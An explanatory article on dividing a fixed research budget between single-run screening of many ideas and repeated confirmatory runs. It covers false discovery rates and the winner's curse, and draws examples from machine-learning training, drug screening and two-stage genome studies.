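# Dividing Research Compute between Cheap Screening Runs and Confirmatory Replication

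## What screening and confirmatory runs are, and why apparent wins shrink

Two-stage testing is a way to divide a fixed research budget when there are many ideas to try and every test is noisy. Researchers give each idea one cheap test, then spend the rest of the budget retesting those that scored well. Drug companies search chemical libraries for active compounds this way, geneticists search the genome for variants linked to disease, and machine-learning groups sort through changes to how they train a model.

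A machine-learning group might have 1,000 ideas for improving its training recipe, such as a new way to filter the data or a different learning-rate schedule. It tests an idea by training a small model in a short run with that one change, then comparing the model's benchmark score with that of the current recipe, the baseline. The group has enough compute for about 1,460 such runs. It could test every idea once and adopt whatever beats the baseline. It could test 183 ideas eight times each and leave the other 817 untested. Or it could test all 1,000 once and use the remaining 460 or so runs to repeat the promising ones.

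In that last plan, the low-compute first tests are screening runs. The repeats are confirmatory runs, which test a promising idea at higher power by using more random seeds, more evaluation items or a larger model. An apparent win is an idea that looks better than the baseline in screening, whether or not it really is better. The confirmation share is the fraction of the budget that goes to confirmatory runs.

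The choice among these plans depends on how many apparent wins are real and how much of a gain remains when it is measured again.

### Noise, power and false discoveries

Training a model involves chance. A random seed fixes the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data, so the same code with a new seed gives a new score. The noise floor is the spread of those scores. For n runs of identical code with scores x₁ to xₙ and average x̄, the usual estimate is

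σ = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ]

Results can vary widely between runs of the same training method. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) lists five runs of one method in which the agent made a particular click at rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. Averaging r runs reduces the noise from σ to σ/√r, so halving it takes four times the compute.

Some automated research systems account for the noise floor in their rules for accepting results. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which works on spacecraft control problems, measures seed noise before it accepts any improvement. It first judges each new run on a single seed, which takes little compute. It then reruns its best result with other seeds, and promotes it only if it beats the baseline by at least two noise units and meets a hard safety constraint on every seed.

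The base rate is the share of tested ideas that really improve on the baseline:

p = real improvements / ideas tested

Researchers do not observe p directly. It depends on how well they guess what to try and how thoroughly previous work has already explored the area.

Power is the probability that a test detects a real improvement of a given size. Suppose the group counts an idea as an apparent win when its measured gain exceeds z noise units, with z = 1.645 so that an idea with no effect passes 5% of the time. For a true gain δ and r runs per idea,

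power = 1 − Φ(z − δ√r / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A true gain of 1.5σ, tested once, gets through with probability 0.44. Three runs raise that to 0.83. If the gain is half as large, the same power takes four times as many runs.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of accepted ideas that are not real improvements. If α is the chance that a useless idea passes, then to a close approximation (it divides one average count by another)

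false discovery rate = α(1 − p) / [α(1 − p) + power × p]

People often take a 5% threshold to mean that 5% of their discoveries are wrong. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, works through 1,000 tests of candidate drugs to show why this is a mistake. If 100 of the drugs work and the tests have power 0.8, 80 real effects pass. So do 5% of the 900 inactive drugs, which is 45. Of the 125 positives, 36% are false. The formula gives the following rates at the same 5% threshold:

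| Base rate | Power 0.8 | Power 0.44 | Power 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 10% | 20% |
| 10% | 36% | 50% | 69% |
| 2% | 75% | 85% | 92% |

The low base rate of real effects is the main reason positive results are unreliable. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) gives a rule of thumb: if there are R real effects for every null one, a positive result is more likely true than false only when power × R is larger than the significance threshold α. At a base rate of 2%, R is about 0.02, so with a 5% threshold a positive result is more likely false than true even if the test has perfect power.

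### The winner's curse

So far an apparent win has been either real or false. The size of the gain is a separate problem, because the winner's curse also affects ideas that do work: the best-scoring candidate's measured gain tends to exceed its true gain, since it got chosen for its score. In symbols,

winner's curse = E[measured gain of the winner − true gain of the winner]

and this is positive even when every individual measurement is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, made the point for business decisions, where an executive who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment on average.

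The simplest case is one in which none of the N ideas does anything. Every measured gain is then a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the group picks the largest. Write M for the average size of that largest draw, in units of σ. For any positive number t,

e^(tM) ≤ E[e^(t × largest draw)] ≤ N e^(t²/2)

The left-hand step is Jensen's inequality. The right-hand step replaces the largest of N positive terms by the sum of all N, each of which averages e^(t²/2). Taking logarithms gives M ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2, and the choice t = √(2 ln N) makes the right-hand side as small as it can be:

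M ≤ √(2 ln N)

For very large N the bound is close to the truth. At the sizes a research group deals with, it runs high:

| Ideas tested (N) | Average best score when nothing works, in units of σ | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

A better approximation subtracts (ln ln N + ln 4π − 2γ)/√(8 ln N), with γ ≈ 0.577. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a mathematics paper, gives this expansion, which yields 3.27 for 1,000 ideas. It also notes that independent draws are asymptotically the worst case, so the winner among a thousand near-copies of one idea would be less inflated than the winner among a thousand unrelated ideas.

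Real ideas differ in quality, and that softens the curse. Let the true gains g follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², and let the measured gain be x = g + noise, with noise variance σ². The best estimate of g given x is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of g and x divided by the variance of x:

E[g | x] = μ + h(x − μ), with h = s² / (s² + σ²)

So the true gain is the measured one shrunk towards the average idea, by signal variance over total variance. The formula holds for the winner too, because the group chose it by looking only at the scores, and the other ideas' scores carry no further information about this one. The winner measures μ + M√(s² + σ²) on average, and the overstatement comes to

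M σ² / √(s² + σ²)

If a group screens 1,000 ideas whose true gains average zero (μ = 0) and vary as much as the noise (s = σ), the winner's measured gain is 4.6σ and its true gain is 2.3σ. If the true gains vary only a third as much as the noise, the winner's measured gain is 3.4σ and its true gain is 0.34σ. The measured gains are close enough that the group can tell little from the winner's score alone about which case it is in.

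Wide gaps between the options' true values also reduce the expected disappointment, though by less than first reported. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) recomputed their figures for three options after a reader found an error in the simulation. When all three have the same true value, the expected disappointment is 0.85 noise units. When the true values are one unit apart, it is 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22), even though the decision-maker picks the right option 73% of the time. At three units apart, it falls to 0.07.

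The shrinkage formula has done reasonably well in a direct test. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions, four candidates at a time, and measured each candidate on a small selection set and on held-out questions. They then compared the fraction of the winner's lead over the average candidate that survived on the held-out questions with the fraction the formula predicted. Across nine settings, the two fractions differed by 0.064 on average under the normal model, and by 0.034 when the prediction used the actual distribution of effects. With 16 selection questions, only 1 to 51% of the lead survived. Predictions for single settings in the loops' ordinary operation were sometimes off by several points, so the formula is better at describing a whole programme of experiments than at correcting one result.

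It also assumes normally distributed true gains, which is doubtful where most ideas do nothing and a few do a lot. A more general rule, Tweedie's formula, replaces the straight line with

E[g | x] = x + σ² × (slope of ln f at x)

where f is the density of measured gains over all the ideas. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes its use in genetics, where the attraction is that f can come from the observed scores alone, with no assumption about how the true effects are distributed. Estimating the slope in the far tail, where the winners are and the data are thin, is the hard part.

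Correcting the scores may not change which idea ranks first. If every idea has had one run with the same noise, the straight-line rule shrinks all the scores by the same proportion and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when some scores are noisier than others. In the discussion under the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a commenter describes ten boxes of coins. One has an exact label of 50, and the other nine have very noisy labels, the highest of which is 60. All nine actually hold 45 coins, so choosing the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50. A group faces the same problem when it compares an idea it has run once with an idea it has run ten times. Other commenters reasonably asked where the prior should come from, since h depends on the spread of true gains, which the group may never have measured.

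Confirmatory runs avoid that difficulty. A new run with a new seed has independent noise with mean zero, so the luck that put an idea at the top of the screening list does not carry over. The average of the new runs is therefore an unbiased estimate of the true gain, whatever the prior, as long as the group does not also select on those runs.

Fresh data, however, corrects only errors that change from one sample to the next. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates matching refugees to cities when no policy can beat random assignment. Standard evaluations that relied on a predictive model still reported employment gains of around 60%. The paper shows that splitting the data does not fix such evaluations when the model's errors are systematic. Simple averages over a finite list of options do not have this problem. A training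 group faces a similar danger when every run shares a flaw, such as a benchmark that rewards the wrong thing, because running eight more seeds would only give a more precise measurement of the flawed quantity.

### What the budget buys

Feng, Basu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal design for high-throughput screening via false discovery rate control*, write the cost of a two-stage drug screen as an identity that carries over to training runs unchanged:

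total cost = (c₁ × r₁ × m) + (c₂ × r₂ × k)

Here m is the number of ideas, r₁ the number of screening runs for each and c₁ the cost of one of those runs. The group keeps k candidates and gives each one r₂ confirmatory runs at a cost of c₂ apiece. The confirmation share is the second bracket divided by the total. The group does not set k freely once it has fixed a threshold, because on average

k = m × [α(1 − p) + power × p]

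When the base rate is low, nearly all of k comes from the false-positive (α) term, so most of the confirmation budget goes to ideas that do nothing.

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Of the group's 1,000 ideas, 20 have a true gain of 1.5σ each, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one screening run, and the other 980 have no effect. The group knows the baseline score precisely from many runs, screens each idea once, and uses the 5% threshold. It then gives each apparent win eight confirmatory runs and accepts the idea if its average gain over those eight, excluding the screening run, is more than 0.75σ, half the true gain. The average of eight runs has a standard deviation of σ/√8 = 0.35σ, so the cutoff is 2.12 standard deviations above zero and 2.12 below the true gain. An idea with no effect passes confirmation 1.7% of the time, and an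 idea with a true gain passes 98.3% of the time.

| | Ideas with no effect | Real improvements | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 980 | 20 | 98% |
| After screening (1,000 runs) | 49 | 8.8 | 85% |
| After confirmation (464 runs) | 0.8 | 8.7 | 9% |

The group ends up with about nine real improvements and one false one. If it had spent the same 1,464 runs on 183 ideas, with eight runs each and the same cut, it would have found 3.6 real improvements and accepted 3.0 false ones. A stricter cut of 3σ on the single screening run would also do worse, passing 1.3 real ideas and 1.3 useless ones. Colquhoun recommends roughly a three-sigma rule to keep the false discovery rate under 5%, but that advice relies on assumptions that favour real effects.

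The winner's curse is severe in this example. The 58 apparent wins show an average gain of 2.1σ in screening, but their average true gain is 0.23σ. Screening scores barely separate the real improvements, which average 2.4σ, from the useless ideas, which average 2.1σ. The highest score among all 1,000 ideas is typically around 3.5σ. An idea with that score has a 56% chance of being real and an expected true gain of 0.84σ, about a quarter of its measured gain. The straight-line formula would give 0.18σ, which is far too low because the true gains take only two values and are far from normally distributed. After confirmation, the accepted ideas average 1.46σ on their eight new runs, against a true average of 1.37σ. The small excess remains because confirmation also selects ideas by their measured scores.

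Confirmatory runs do not recover the eleven real improvements that the group lost. Nearly all of them failed their one screening run, and no later run tests them again.

The assumptions that useless ideas have no effect and that the baseline is measured exactly both matter a good deal. In practice, useless ideas are often harmful. Hu and Tang found that after the first round only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace. If each of the 980 useless ideas made the model worse by 1σ, only 4 would pass screening instead of 49, and the false share of apparent wins would drop from 85% to 31%. A badly measured baseline can raise the false share, because every idea is compared with it and its error enters all 1,000 measured gains. If the group had run the baseline only once and got a score 1σ too low, 254 of the 980 useless ideas would have passed. A few dozen extra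 baseline runs would guard against this and take little compute.

Eight confirmatory runs for each of 58 candidates make 464 runs, which take up 32% of all compute if a confirmatory run uses as much as a screening run. If each confirmatory run uses ten times as much, perhaps because it trains a larger model, the same plan uses as much compute as 5,640 screening runs, and confirmation takes up 82% of it. A group held to its original budget would have enough compute left after screening for 46 of these larger runs, fewer than one per candidate.

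## The case for wide screening and a short confirmation list, from drug discovery

Drug discovery laboratories often test several hundred thousand compounds once each, then retest about one in a hundred. Active compounds are rare and hard to predict, so any compound left untested might have been one that worked. Measuring every compound many times would catch nearly all the active ones, but most of the money would go to compounds that do nothing.

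### From one measurement to a confirmed hit

A search at Scripps Research in Florida followed the usual sequence. Smith, Janovick and colleagues (2020), in *Rescue of mutant gonadotropin-releasing hormone receptor function independent of cognate receptor activity*, looked for compounds that restore function to a mutant hormone receptor that misfolds and gets stuck inside the cell. Their assay (laboratory test) used cells with the mutant receptor and a dye that glows when the receptor responds to its hormone.

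| Step | Compounds tested | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Original assay, one measurement each | 646,275 | 4,820 (0.75%) |
| Original assay, three measurements each | 4,809 | 1,668 (35%) |
| Different assay | 4,809 | 812 (17%) |
| Original assay at ten doses | 662 | 420 (63%) |
| Original assay, fresh samples | 74 | 70 (95%) |

The team counted a compound as a hit if its response passed 11.4% on a scale set by control compounds. About a third of the hits passed a retest in the same assay. Even fewer were active in the different assay, which measured another product of the same signalling pathway by another optical method. The team also ran a counter-screen, which repeated the original test on cells with the receptor gene switched off. In those cells, 32 compounds still made the dye glow, presumably by acting on something other than the receptor.

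The team kept 662 compounds that had passed both assays and the counter-screen and had no record of being hits in many unrelated screens. It tested each one at ten concentrations to get a dose-response curve. A real drug effect normally grows with the dose, and the curve gives the concentration at which the effect reaches half its maximum. The team then bought or made fresh powder of 74 of the best compounds, in case the library's stored samples were impure or had decayed.

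All this checking took far fewer measurements than the screen. If all three assays used triplicates throughout, the retests took about 43,000 measurements and the dose-response curves about 60,000, compared with 646,000 for the screen. Confirmation would then make up 14% of the total cost, assuming every measurement cost the same.

The different assay is necessary because some compounds produce a false signal every time. They may glow by themselves, clump together or react with the assay's chemicals. Boldini, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Assisted Hit Prioritization for High Throughput Screening in Drug Discovery*, point out that repeating the same measurement exposes only random fluctuation and accidents such as dust in a well, while dose-response curves can also expose many of these consistent false signals. Some false positives still produce clear dose-response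 curves. In *Assay for high-throughput screening of inhibitors of the ASC-PYD inflammasome core filament*, a screen of 10,100 compounds in duplicate left four non-toxic candidates with such curves, and a test for interference with the assay then showed that all four were false positives. *Solution structure of the Hop TPR2A domain and investigation of target druggability* describes a larger search, of more than 80,000 compounds, that produced no hits worth pursuing after counter-screens and a second assay removed the false ones.

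### How many hits survive a retest

The Scripps hit rate is typical, and its confirmation rate is a little low. Boldini and colleagues collected 17 public screens, most of them with around 300,000 compounds. The median hit rate was 0.7%, and in the median screen 48% of the hits failed confirmation. Failure rates ranged from 11% to 91%, and the range would probably have been wider if the collection had not excluded screens with rates below 5% or above 95%. *Towards a systematic assessment of assay interference* measured hit rates per compound instead of per screen. Among 327,532 compounds, each tested in more than 257 assays, the median compound was a hit in 0.4% of its assays.

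The share of hits that hold up on retesting can be much lower in very large screens. In *Novel inhibitors that target bacterial virulence*, Miljkovic, Lozano and colleagues (2023) tested 1.65 million compounds from the drug company GSK for the ability to stop *Shigella* bacteria surviving inside human immune cells. They found 23,118 hits, a rate of 1.4%, but only about 10% of those they retested in duplicate were active again. They also kept 967 compounds that had looked strong in the first screen but failed the retest, which is risky given the winner's curse.

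A low confirmation rate can result from a harder retest as well as from flukes in the screen. In *Identification of Small Molecule Inhibitors of Clostridium perfringens ε-Toxin Cytotoxicity*, 17% of 915 hits passed a retest in triplicate, but the retest used a higher dose of the toxin that the compounds had to block. Some of the failures may have been compounds with a real but weaker effect.

### Why screening first saves money

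Cai and Sun (2017), in *Optimal Screening and Discovery of Sparse Signals*, worked out how many measurements each stage needs. Suppose a library has n compounds, of which s are active, and the laboratory wants to keep a list of k. Let Δ be the smallest effect worth finding, in units of the noise in one measurement. To shorten the list to k without losing most of the active compounds, the screen must measure each compound at least

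N₁ = 2 ln(n/k) / Δ²

times. The average of N₁ measurements puts an active compound about Δ√N₁ noise units above zero, and roughly k of the n inactive compounds get above √(2 ln(n/k)) by luck. The active compounds have to clear that height. Separating them from the inactive ones still on the list then takes a further

N₂ = 2 ln(k/s) / Δ²

measurements each. The two numbers add up to 2 ln(n/s)/Δ², whatever k is. An active compound therefore needs the same number of measurements under every plan, and the whole saving comes from inactive compounds that drop out after the first N₁.

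Cai and Sun applied these formulas to a library of 51,840 compounds, of which they estimated that 451 were active. With Δ = 1 and every measurement at the same price, their figures give these totals:

| Compounds kept after screening | Screening measurements each | Confirmatory measurements each | Total measurements | Confirmation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (no screening) | 0 | 9.4 | 487,000 | 100% |
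| 10,000 | 3.3 | 6.2 | 233,000 | 27% |
| 4,000 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 282,000 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 1.6 | 411,000 | 0.4% |

Screening first can halve the work, but a very short list loses most of that saving because the laboratory has to measure the whole library many times before it can safely discard so much of it. The formulas give minimums for very large libraries. At the minimum, an active compound with an effect of exactly Δ has only about a 50% chance of making the list.

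### Splitting a fixed budget

A laboratory usually starts with a budget rather than a target. Feng and colleagues fix the budget and look for the plan that finds the most active compounds. They use a two-group mixture model in which each compound is active with probability p. The average of r measurements of an inactive compound follows a normal distribution f₀ with mean zero and variance σ²/r. For an active compound, the distribution f₁ also has mean zero, because effects can go in either direction, but its variance is τ² + σ²/r, where τ² is the variance of the true effects.

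The model gives each compound a local false discovery rate, which is the probability that it is inactive given its score x:

Lfdr(x) = (1 − p) f₀(x) / [(1 − p) f₀(x) + p f₁(x)]

The ordinary false discovery rate is an average over all accepted compounds, while this one applies to a single compound. With the values that Feng and colleagues fitted to a real screen (p = 1.3% and τ = 2.3σ), a compound whose only measurement is 3σ from zero has an 81% chance of being inactive. If the average of six measurements were 3σ from zero, the chance would be almost zero.

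Their program tries each combination of screening repeats and number of hits kept. For each one, it simulates the screen 100 times, keeps the compounds with the lowest local false discovery rates, and spends the remaining money on confirmatory measurements of those compounds. It then accepts the longest list of compounds whose average local false discovery rate stays under the target. The program chooses the combination with the most confirmed hits. The final decision uses only the confirmatory measurements, whereas some genomics designs pool the data from both stages.

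In simulations with 500 compounds, this search found more active compounds than a fixed plan at the same cost. The fixed plan measured every compound ten times and kept those more than two standard deviations from zero.

Feng and colleagues then used the same 51,840 compounds as Cai and Sun, from a search for compounds that stop a protein fragment from clumping in Alzheimer's disease. The fitted base rate implies about 684 active compounds. The real costs were unavailable, so the team assumed a budget of $500,000, a price of $1 for a screening measurement, and various prices for a confirmatory measurement with a third of the variance. The last column below is the cost of confirmation divided by the budget.

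| Price of a confirmatory measurement | Screening measurements each | Hits kept | Confirmatory measurements each | Expected true hits | Confirmation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 7 | 4,936 | 13 | 524 | 26% |
| $5 | 7 | 3,036 | 10 | 505 | 30% |
| $10 | 7 | 1,836 | 7 | 486 | 26% |
| $50 | 6 | 1,136 | 3 | 444 | 34% |

The $5 plan costs $514,680, slightly more than the budget. Nine confirmatory measurements per hit would fit the budget and lower the share to 27%. In every row, between 6% and 7% of the confirmed hits are false.

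The confirmation share hardly changes as the price of confirmation rises 25-fold. The best response to a higher price is to keep fewer hits and measure each one fewer times, with a modest loss of 15% of the true hits. Screening is worthwhile even in the $2 row, where a confirmatory measurement gives more precision per dollar than a screening measurement.

### How often to repeat the screen

The best plans measure the whole library six or seven times before dropping anything, whereas normal practice, according to Cai and Sun, is one measurement in the screen and two in confirmation.

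The model shows how much a laboratory loses by relying on a single measurement. The next table uses the fitted values and the $50 price, and assumes that the laboratory measures each hit three more times to confirm it and keeps as many hits as the remaining money allows.

| Screening measurements each | Hits kept | Active compounds among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,987 | 304 |
| 2 | 2,642 | 382 |
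| 3 | 2,296 | 421 |
| 4 | 1,950 | 443 |
| 6 | 1,259 | 462 |
| 8 | 568 | 444 |

With one screening measurement per compound, more than half of the 684 active compounds never reach confirmation, however good the later tests are. The laboratory could keep three times as many hits and confirm each with one measurement, but that list would still contain only about 400 active compounds. The second and third screening measurements provide about three-quarters of the possible gain, and measurements after the fourth add little.

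Cai and Sun found a similar loss in the actual data, which had three readings for each compound. They used the first two to discard compounds and the third to confirm the rest, so each stage had only one measurement. They ended up with 67 compounds and estimated that they had missed 87% of the active ones.

The case for screening seven times depends on the assumed budget, which would pay for almost ten passes through the library. Since the library is fixed, spare money can only buy repeats. With $200,000 instead of $500,000, the same calculation favours two screening measurements over one or three. The machine-learning group in the earlier example had the budget for fewer than one and a half passes through its 1,000 ideas, so it could not run a second full screen. A group that can easily think of more ideas could also spend its money on testing those, an option the model leaves out.

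### How short the list can be

A laboratory can also use its confirmation list to judge how good its screen is, but a very short list is a poor guide. The evidence comes from docking, in which a computer fits each molecule into a three-dimensional model of a protein and scores the fit. Docking is the cheap screening stage, and the laboratory then tests the best-scoring molecules to confirm the results.

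Brian Shoichet's group, in *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025), docked 1.7 billion molecules against β-lactamase, an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to antibiotics, and tested 1,521 of them in the laboratory. Compared with an earlier screen of 99 million molecules, from which only 44 were tested, the hit rate doubled, the hits were more potent, and there were about fifty times as many inhibitors. Most of the increase in inhibitors must come from running 35 times as many tests. When the group drew smaller samples from the 1,521 results, the hit rate stabilized only once a sample had several hundred molecules.

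Sampling error explains much of this. If the true hit rate were 20%, a test of 44 molecules would have a standard error of 6 percentage points, so observed rates anywhere from 8 to 32% would be unsurprising. With 400 molecules, the standard error would be 2 points. Laboratories usually test only dozens of docked molecules, which makes many comparisons between docking methods unreliable. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, for example, found better compounds in a library of 2.6 billion molecules than in one of 7 million, but only 34 molecules from the smaller library had been tested, so that search was underpowered.

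The β-lactamase results support wide screening. The larger library contained better molecules, and hit rates rose steadily with the docking score, so this quick calculation was a useful guide to what to test. The results also suggest that a confirmation list of a few dozen molecules is too short, since many more active molecules ranked lower.

Testing everything may be unnecessary when similar candidates get similar scores. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* describes a method that docks a small sample, then searches among the chemical relatives of the best molecules. In a library of 13.2 billion molecules, it found half of the top scorers by docking 0.03% of the library, and 80% by docking 0.15%. This is a strong argument against docking the whole library, at least where a reliable measure of similarity exists. Similarity predicts laboratory results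 less well. After the Scripps team had confirmed 70 of its 74 fresh samples, it bought or made 91 more molecules to follow them up, and only six were active and selective.

### What the budget model leaves out

The calculations above assume that errors are independent, so that averaging seven measurements cuts the noise by a factor of √7. Real errors often depend on where a compound sits on the test plate, so a compound that stays in the same well has the same error each time. In *Quantitative assessment of hit detection and confirmation*, Wu, Liu and Sui (2008) measured every compound 42 times to find out which hits were real. In their data, the noise departed from a normal distribution at the extremes, so error rates calculated from a normal distribution did not match the actual ones. Estimating the noise distribution from the data gave false discovery rates very close to the observed ones.

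The base rate is also uncertain. Feng and colleagues fitted their model separately to each of the three sets of readings from the Alzheimer's screen. One set gave a base rate of 8.0%, and the others gave 1.3% and 1.7%. In the same library, a rate of 8.0% would mean about 4,200 active compounds, and 1.3% would mean about 700. The team based its plans on the 1.3% figure, but the best split could be quite different at 8.0%.

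A more serious problem is the assumption that a compound active in the screen is also active in confirmation. In the Scripps search, fewer than half of the 1,668 hits that repeated in the original assay were also active in a different assay. Some of the rest may be real effects that the second assay was not sensitive enough to detect, but many are probably artefacts. The model would count an artefact as an active compound, so repeating the screen six or seven times would only make the artefact more likely to reach the confirmation list.

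Artefacts can also have the highest scores, for instance when a compound itself glows strongly. Boldini and colleagues trained a classifier on each screen to find hits that did not fit the general pattern of active compounds. In 15 of the 17 screens, this identified real hits better than ranking by signal strength, and it took less than 30 seconds to run per screen. A laboratory with such a quick check, or a different assay it can run early, may gain more from using it than from repeating the screen a seventh time. The same applies to any quick test that predicts the final outcome poorly.

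## The case for pooling screening and confirmation data, from genomics

Feng and colleagues' drug-screening plan does not use a compound's screening score once the compound is on the confirmation list. Geneticists usually worked the same way until statisticians showed how much evidence this discards. Joint analysis instead combines a candidate's screening and confirmation data and applies a threshold that accounts for the selection step.

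### A genome study in two stages

Human DNA is almost the same in everyone, but at millions of positions, called markers, people commonly differ by a single letter. A genome-wide association study compares how often each letter occurs at these markers in people who have a disease (cases) and people who do not (controls). A letter that is clearly more common among the cases may raise the risk of the disease, or may be close to another difference that does.

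A commercial chip reads several hundred thousand markers from one person's DNA. Hardly any of them are related to the disease, so the base rate is tiny. At a 5% threshold, about 25,000 of 500,000 irrelevant markers would pass by chance. Studies therefore often divide the 5% by the number of markers (the Bonferroni correction), which limits the chance of any false positive in the study to at most 5%.

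A two-stage study saves money by using the chip on only part of its sample. For the remaining people, it reads only the markers that scored best in the first part, using a custom panel that costs more per marker. In the machine-learning example, a marker corresponds to an idea and a person to a run with a new seed.

### Why the screening data still count

Skol, Scott and colleagues (2006) argued in *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* that studies should keep their screening scores after choosing which markers to confirm. If a study discards the scores, its confirmation stage treats a marker that barely made the cut the same as one that cleared it by a wide margin, although the evidence for them is quite different.

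A study could split its sample in half and require a marker to pass a threshold α in both halves, or it could test the whole sample once at α². Both rules let through the same share of irrelevant markers. With α = 5% (one-sided), a marker whose expected score in the whole sample is 4 noise units passes both halves 78% of the time and the single test 88% of the time. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (Thomas, Casey and colleagues, 2009) cites this result as a reason why merely repeating a study on a second random sample is a poor use of data.

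Joint analysis combines the scores from the two stages. If a share π of the sample is in the screening stage, and z₁ and z₂ are a marker's scores in the two stages, each in units of its own noise, then

z_joint = √π × z₁ + √(1 − π) × z₂

The squares of the weights add up to one, so the joint score of an irrelevant marker has a standard deviation of one, just like z₁ and z₂. The joint score is essentially the score the marker would have had if the study had analysed everyone at once.

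The threshold has to be stricter than for a replication. A replication tests only the k markers on the list, so it can divide the 5% by k. Joint analysis reuses the scores that put those markers on the list, so it has to allow for all M markers in the study. It needs a cutoff C_joint such that, for an irrelevant marker,

P(|z₁| > C₁ and |z_joint| > C_joint) = 0.05 / M

where C₁ is the screening cutoff. Because a marker has to clear both cutoffs, C_joint can be slightly lower than the cutoff for a one-stage study.

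Skol and colleagues considered a study with 1,000 cases and 1,000 controls that screens every marker in half of the sample and follows up 10% of the markers in the other half. Analyzing the follow-up data alone gave 26% power to detect a real association, while analyzing the data from both stages together gave 74%. Testing every marker in the whole sample gave 75%.

A calculation with 300,000 markers reproduces these figures to within about a point. The cutoff is 4.79 noise units for replication, which tests 30,000 markers, and 5.23 for joint analysis, which tests all 300,000. A marker with 75% power in the full sample has an expected score of 5.91 there, but only 5.91/√2 = 4.18 in half of it. Pooling therefore raises the expected score by 1.73 and the cutoff by only 0.44.

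Much smaller studies do nearly as well. Skol and colleagues found that a design with 34% of the full genotyping (reading of markers) kept 72% power. Screening 30% of the people on all the markers, then testing the other 70% on only 5% of the markers, takes about that much genotyping, since 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.335. By the calculation above, replication alone would have 55% power in that design. It loses less power here than in the half-and-half design because less of the data is in the screening stage. A shorter list of markers also raises its power by lowering its cutoff. In the half-and-half design, following up 1% of the markers instead of 10% would raise the power of replication alone from 27% to 42%. Skol and colleagues recommend joint analysis for all two-stage genome studies, especially those that screen at least 30% of the sample and follow up at least 1% of the markers.

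They found an exception when the effect is much larger in the confirmation stage than in screening, because the weak screening data then dilute the strong new data. By the same calculation, the effect in the half-and-half design would have to be a little more than twice as large before replication did better than joint analysis. Smaller differences matter less. When Stanhope and Skol (2012), in *Improved Minimum Cost and Maximum Power Two Stage Genome-Wide Association Study Designs*, made the risk variant 10% rarer in the confirmation stage than planned, joint analysis lost 5 to 10% of its power.

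### How much to spend on each stage

Thomas and colleagues report the cheapest design for a study of 500,000 markers when the custom panel costs about 17.5 times as much per marker as the chip. The study screens 30% of its participants and follows up the roughly 1,850 markers that pass a significance threshold of 0.0037. Screening takes 87% of the budget, and the whole study costs 40% as much as a one-stage study with the same power.

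For each person in the sample, screening requires 0.30 × 500,000 = 150,000 chip readings, and confirmation costs as much as another 0.70 × 1,850 × 17.5 = 22,700. The sum is 35% of the 500,000 readings per person in a one-stage study. The two-stage study's total cost is 40% of the one-stage study's, rather than 35%, which implies that it needs about 16% more people. Thomas and colleagues note that a study can avoid most of this extra recruitment and still save a lot of money by choosing a design close to the cheapest one.

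The confirmation share here is 13%, about half that in Feng and colleagues' drug-screening plans, mainly because fewer than 0.4% of markers go forward, compared with 2 to 10% of compounds. The share falls further when each follow-up costs more. If the study also tests five neighbouring markers for every hit, the best design screens 49% of the people, uses a much stricter screening threshold, and spends only 5% on confirmation.

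These plans put the same proportion of cases and controls into each stage. Stanhope and Skol dropped that restriction and cut costs by up to 40% more when controls outnumbered cases. The noise in a comparison depends on 1/(number of cases) + 1/(number of controls), so a large surplus of controls adds little precision. In a study with 1,000 cases and 8,000 controls, screening 30% of each group takes 2,700 chips, but screening 533 cases and 533 controls gives the same precision with 1,066. The surplus controls can wait for the confirmation stage, where each person costs much less to test. That stage then has fewer cases left, which limits how many the study can move into screening. With equal numbers of cases and controls, dropping the restriction saves almost nothing.

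Stanhope and Skol also asked how a study should change if it loses part of its funding. They took designs with 78% power, halved the budget, and searched for the best design within the smaller budget. Power fell to 44% with equal numbers of cases and controls, but only to 68% with eight controls per case. The new designs screened a smaller part of the sample, sent fewer markers forward, and tested those markers in more people. So a research group that loses half its compute should probably not shrink both stages in proportion.

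### Pooling with a target for false discoveries

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive, which is stricter than most research groups need. *False discovery rate control in two-stage designs* (Zehetmayer and Posch, 2012) compares pooled data with confirmation data alone when the aim is to keep the false discovery rate at 5%. One simulation, with 1,000 hypotheses of which 10 are real, is close to the machine-learning example.

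| Candidates kept after screening | Real effects found by pooling, weaker effects | Gain over confirmation data alone | Real effects found by pooling, stronger effects | Gain over confirmation data alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 13% | 5.0 | 2% |
| 50 | 2.8 | 25% | 6.2 | 4% |
| 100 | 3.1 | 33% | 6.5 | 6% |

Pooling helps most when effects are weak, the list is long, and the screening stage holds more of the data. With a different rule for choosing candidates, the gain was about 8% in one setting and rose to 22% when the screening stage took half of the observations. Zehetmayer, Bauer and Posch (2005) had earlier studied small screening stages and found little difference between the two methods.

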